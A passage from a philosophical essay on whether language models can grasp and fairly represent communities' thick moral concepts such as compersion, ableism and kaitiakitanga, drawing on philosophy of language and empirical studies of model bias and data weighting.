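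It does seem that nobody could work out which acts are cruel without seeing the point of the concept. Mocking a child's stammer is cruel, and so is leaving a dog in a hot car or giving a prisoner false hope, but a surgeon who causes far more pain isn't cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common except that they are cruel. R. M. Hare disagreed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought an outsider could compare new cases with old ones, notice the similarities and work out what the insiders would say. McDowell's defenders answer that only someone who sees the point of the concept will notice the right similarities.

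Compersion raises the same difficulty. Kerista's website describes it as positive feelings about a partner's other intimacies. Suppose a man is pleased that his wife has a lover because he gets the house to himself. His feelings fit this description, but most polyamorous people would probably say that he is glad for himself and not for her. A woman who spends the evening jealous but also happy for her partner is a harder case. She doesn't have compersion if it is the antithesis of jealousy, as Kerista's glossary claims, but she may be doing well if it is something people work towards. To decide whether she has it, we have to think about what the concept is for.

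Williams held that an anthropologist must imaginatively grasp the point of a community's moral concept, without having to accept it. A historian who has no objection to sex outside marriage can predict well enough what a Victorian vicar would have called unchaste. So people probably don't have to share a community's outlook to apply its concepts, but they do have to understand it.

A language model learns from many old cases, much as Hare's outsider would. But if a model applied "compersion" to new cases as well as polyamorists do, this wouldn't prove Hare right, because the training text contains the community's praise and complaints as well as descriptions of what people did. Such a model may still be enough for the optimistic argument, since a user who wonders whether polyamorists would call her feeling compersion needs a good prediction, whatever is going on inside the model.

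Prediction is less useful when people are changing a concept. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, mention the activists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries who wanted the concept of rape to include assaults by a husband. A model trained on the law books of 1850 could have correctly predicted that judges would not call this rape. The activists knew that too, but argued that the reasons rape is wrong apply equally within marriage. A model can produce an argument like that, but its conclusion will be an error on a test that scores models on how well they match existing usage.

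### Disabled people's verdicts on models

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people based on the belief that non-disabled ways of being are superior. This thick concept owes much to disabled activists, and researchers have asked disabled people how well models apply it.

The first results were poor. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) had language models, toxicity classifiers and 190 participants rate 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. The AI systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, and rated ableism erratically.

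Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, got a more favourable result with GPT-4o. They had 110 disabled people read short stories about characters with disabilities like their own, mark anything ableist, explain the problem and suggest better wording. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these notes with GPT-4o's. This second group agreed with both sets equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human notes.

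The design probably helped the model, since GPT-4o had written the stories itself and the human annotators were told to sound objective, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal anecdotes, which are much of what a disabled person could add. Ableism is also no longer a niche concept, since style guides for journalists and psychologists explain it. Models could do worse on concepts that depend on less well-documented group knowledge, and the identity-related criteria on which stronger models stopped improving may be evidence of this.

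Even so, this is direct evidence that a model can apply a community's thick concept well enough to satisfy many of its members, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The study also shows how much the members differ, which means no model could agree with all of them. In one story, a blind woman called Emily feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee fills the room. A third of the participants called the line ableist because it treats an everyday task as an achievement.

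### Relying on people who understand better

People often use words they only half understand. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge argues that the man had beliefs about arthritis all along, despite misunderstanding what it was, because other people in his community knew. Putnam made much the same point about elms and beeches.

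*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) extends this kind of reasoning to models. Suppose ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anybody. But if a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a bad article and texts it to a friend, he says something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, which runs from Peano through many other speakers to the article and then to Luke. Luke's own knowledge can't make the connection, because he knows nothing else about Peano.

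A model trained on the same article got the word from the same history. It has never met Peano and may have false information about him, but Luke has false information about him too. If that doesn't stop Luke's word from referring to Peano, it shouldn't stop the model's. Similarly, a model's use of "kaitiakitanga" could refer to the Māori practice even though the model has never looked after a stretch of shore.

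Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled the matter, because much depends on whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. One objection is that it can't, because a member must at least intend to use words as the others do, and a model intends nothing. They reply that the intention can be very slight, since small children refer to things successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. They leave open whether models have even this slight intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, avoid the objection by placing models outside our speech communities. They think models' words refer anyway, because models are sensitive to whether their data is intelligible.

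For moral concepts, the bigger problem is that people can refer to something while being wrong about it, as Luke does with Peano. If a model were in Luke's position with kaitiakitanga, someone who learned about it from the model would be misinformed about the actual concept.

Burge's patient is also better placed than a chatbot to benefit from other people's understanding. He remembers what the doctor told him. A chatbot may accept a correction, but its parameters stay the same, so it can repeat the mistake to the next user. The patient also knows whom to ask. Mandelkern and Linzen note that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make it unclear what some of its words refer to. One such word may be "kaitiakitanga", which both Māori guardians and New Zealand planners use.

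According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought one person can be better than another at seeing that a thick concept applies. Someone might discover from a friend's advice that what they were planning would be cowardly. But few people would decide that abortion is probably wrong because a professor qualified in the subject said so, if they hadn't followed the argument. If Williams is right, a user can reasonably take a model's word that polyamorists would call her feeling compersion, but not that compersion is worth having.

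### Learning the outsiders' version

Relying on others works badly if a model's training text comes mostly from the wrong people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models portray a group as its members do or as outsiders imagine them. They had four models answer questions in the role of people from 16 groups, then compared the answers with those of real members and of outsiders imitating members. The study had 3,200 human participants.

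The researchers asked what it is like to belong to each group and made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 16 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 was told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the task was to rate or paraphrase text.

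They think this happens because text seldom indicates who wrote it. When a text mentions a group, the writer may well be an outsider, and white Americans in particular rarely mention their own race. Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" reduced the problem of imitation but didn't eliminate it.

The models date from 2023, and the study tested how they portray people, not how they explain concepts. But if the explanation is right, obscurity may protect a concept. Hardly anyone uses "amatonormativity" except people who find it useful, so a model learns it mostly from them. A word loses that protection once newspapers and hostile commentators take it up.

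Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, worries more about concepts that a model can define but never uses than about wrong definitions. He argues that as people rely more on models that explain everything in Western terms, other ways of making sense of life will fall out of use, which he calls "generative hermeneutical erasure". His main example comes from the Akan people of West Africa, who speak of *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance that children receive from their father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. He reports that no answer to such questions refers to the Akan concepts. He writes that it is "beside the point" that a model can recite a definition of *ntoro*.

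Four questions are very little evidence, and none of them mentioned Ghana or the Akan. Mollema doesn't think that models should answer along Akan lines by default, so it isn't clear what answer would have satisfied him. He also cites DeepSeek's refusal to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, but censorship explains that better than the rarity of Ai's name. His stronger evidence is research by Atari and colleagues, who found that GPT's values and habits of thought were closest to those of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and New Zealand. One of their tasks was to pick which two of three things belong together, and ChatGPT strongly favoured pairing things by category over pairing them by how they are used. Given bread, lettuce and an oven, for example, pairing by category puts the bread with the lettuce, and pairing by use puts the bread with the oven.

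This supports the claim that models default to some groups' concepts, as do the studies of narrow default answers. It doesn't show that anyone has stopped using a concept as a result, so erasure in Mollema's sense is still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to follow Akan speakers for years and compare those who use chatbots a lot with those who don't.

*Interpretive injustice* (Dominik, 2025) describes a kind of mistake that AI models could easily make, though it doesn't discuss AI. It distinguishes ignorance, where listeners lack a speaker's concept, from misinterpretation, where they have the same word but draw different conclusions from it. Dominik imagines a religious speaker in an atheist society who talks about grace and virtue. The listeners know both words but give them secular meanings, so even a well-meaning summary of the speech attributes to the speaker something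 they never said.

Dominik's article offers an argument and an invented case, but no data. If he is right, the concepts most vulnerable to misinterpretation are those with ordinary names. A model that has never learned "compersion" can at least detect that the word is unfamiliar and look it up, but it has no such warning when a small church uses "grace" in its own sense. Dominik goes too far when he treats even a single misinterpretation as a moral wrong and compares it to a single assault. People often misunderstand one another without wronging anyone, and it matters more whether they listen when the speaker objects.

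A model could also form a version of a concept that neither insiders nor outsiders hold. The philosopher Lena Wang (2026) argued in a conference talk that some models construct social concepts that differ from human ones because of trade-offs in how developers build the models, and that these concepts can replace ours. If millions of people first hear of compersion from a chatbot, its version could become the usual one, even among polyamorists.

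### Choosing which concepts to offer

Even a model that understood every community perfectly would have to decide what to do with their concepts. White supremacists, for example, have a well-developed moral vocabulary. "Race traitor" is a thick concept that picks out white people who marry or side with people of other races and condemns them for it. A model could learn to apply it exactly as they do. Other vocabularies are confused. A wellness group may blame sick people for their illnesses because of their "low vibration", which doesn't exist. A large store of concepts contains all of these, and its size doesn't show which of them anyone should use.

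One might choose the concepts that describe people's experience most accurately. This favours "postpartum depression", which described what was happening to Wendy Sanford better than the idea that she was a bad mother, and counts against "low vibration". But a concept can seem to fit without being accurate. "Race traitor" expresses its users' anger very well, but the idea that people owe loyalty to a race is baseless. People who liked Brock Turner also thought that Falbo's "golden boy" fit him.

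In *Gender and Race* (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed a different test. She asked what we want our concepts for, and argued that we should revise them to serve legitimate purposes such as fighting injustice. Rudolph and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps. People first find out which concept they actually use (the operative concept), then decide which would be better (the target concept), and finally try to get others to adopt it. Haslanger's target concept of a woman is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction.

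Haslanger's test gives a clear reason to prefer "sexual harassment" to "just flirting". But anyone applying it must already have a view of what justice is, and white supremacists could apply it using theirs. A concept designed to expose one injustice can also add to another. Katharine Jenkins objected in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that Haslanger's definition of "woman" leaves out trans women whom nobody around them sees as women.

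Jenkins's objection suggests a third approach, which is to ask the people a concept describes whether they accept it. Someone whom white supremacists call a race traitor would reject the term, and many people who would resent being called "frigid" would accept "asexual". But hardly any harasser would accept "sexual harasser", so not everyone a concept describes can have a veto over it. The approach works best for words people use to understand who they are or what has happened to them, and worst for accusations. Even where it works best, the people described disagree with one another. Some of the LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, for example, said that labels couldn't capture who they were.

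None of these tests is good enough alone. They are more useful for ruling concepts out than for ranking the rest. A concept that rests on false claims, helps people mistreat others and is insulting to the people it describes fails all three, and a chatbot has no reason to offer it as a way of understanding one's life. The chatbot may still need the concept to recognize abuse or to help someone who is leaving the group. So the case for being selective is stronger for what a model recommends than for what it stores.

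### Why no weighting is neutral

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that developers can't avoid these choices by giving every group a fair share of the training data. He is fairly optimistic about models, though. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or religion, which critics think nobody can do. A model has no class or race to forget, and it is trained on text from people of every kind, so Neuman wonders whether it could offer a "view from everywhere".

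He lists several less flattering explanations for why a model might sound impartial. It might be averaging the opinions in its corpus, repeating the views of the professionals who write most of the text, or using phrases that post-training rewarded. To tell these apart, he suggests inventing societies with unfamiliar groups, such as Orins and Belans, and checking whether a model's judgements change when the groups get familiar names. The paper reports no results from such experiments.

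Correcting the mixture doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. Neuman asks whether voices should count according to population, vulnerability, expertise, past exclusion or equal representation, and whether a hateful position should count as much as any other. Suppose a corpus has 900 documents by the majority, 90 by polyamorists and 10 by a racist group. If the developer gives each group equal weight, the polyamorists' share rises from 9 percent to 33 percent, and the racists' share rises from 1 percent to 33 percent. To raise only the polyamorists' share, the developer has to judge that they deserve more of a hearing than the racists, even though the racists can also claim exclusion because websites keep banning them.

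Leaving the corpus alone is also a choice, since it gives the most weight to whoever publishes most. A model trained on the corpus may not even preserve its proportions. Rudolph and colleagues cite a set of images in which cooking was 33 percent more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images raised the difference to 68 percent.

Some weightings are better than others, even though Neuman is right that none is neutral. Librarians and dictionary editors can't be neutral either, and people can still tell a careful dictionary from a bigoted one. Developers should therefore say what they chose and why. Neuman adds that the people affected must be able to correct how a model represents them and to contest its weighting. He also thinks a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.

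### Communities that would rather keep their concepts

Correcting a model's version of a concept assumes that the community wants the model to have one, and some communities may not. A group may hold that certain knowledge should pass only from a particular elder to a particular learner, so that a stranger who gets it from a chatbot has taken something the group didn't offer. Others may fear that hostile people will learn their vocabulary and use it to enter their spaces or mock them. Similar concerns led Te Hiku Media to adopt a licence that limits who may use its recordings and for what.

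Thick concepts give communities another reason for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as parochial because they tend to have a point only within a particular outlook. "Industrious" is praise only to people who think hard work is good in itself. If a model passes on the word "kaitiakitanga" to people who have no ties to the land in question, they may think it just means recycling. Wang and colleagues warn about the long history of outsiders speaking for others. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

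The first reason for wide access is that some people have nobody to ask. Sanford, at home with a new baby, and the teenager who doesn't want romance both needed a concept from a group they hadn't met. Outsiders, such as the official who questioned Carmita Wood, need such concepts too. Access can also spare communities some work. Smith, Chilton and Bragg point out that it is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language.

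It's also unclear who could refuse on a community's behalf. Leaders may want to keep a concept from members who would use it to criticize them. And if a community keeps its own writing out of a corpus, the model may still learn the concept from what other people write about the community, but only in their version.

The answer probably depends on how the concept became public. Brake published a book to persuade people, and the aromantic leaflet is meant for strangers. A chatbot that passes on their ideas with credit is doing what they hoped readers would do. Where a community has always restricted who may learn something, its refusal should usually be final, even though some people who would have benefited from the concept will never hear of it. Many cases fall between these, such as a forum that anyone can read but whose members write only for one another. For those, a glossary that the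 community maintains and can withdraw seems better than training on the forum, because it gives outsiders access and lets members decide what to explain.
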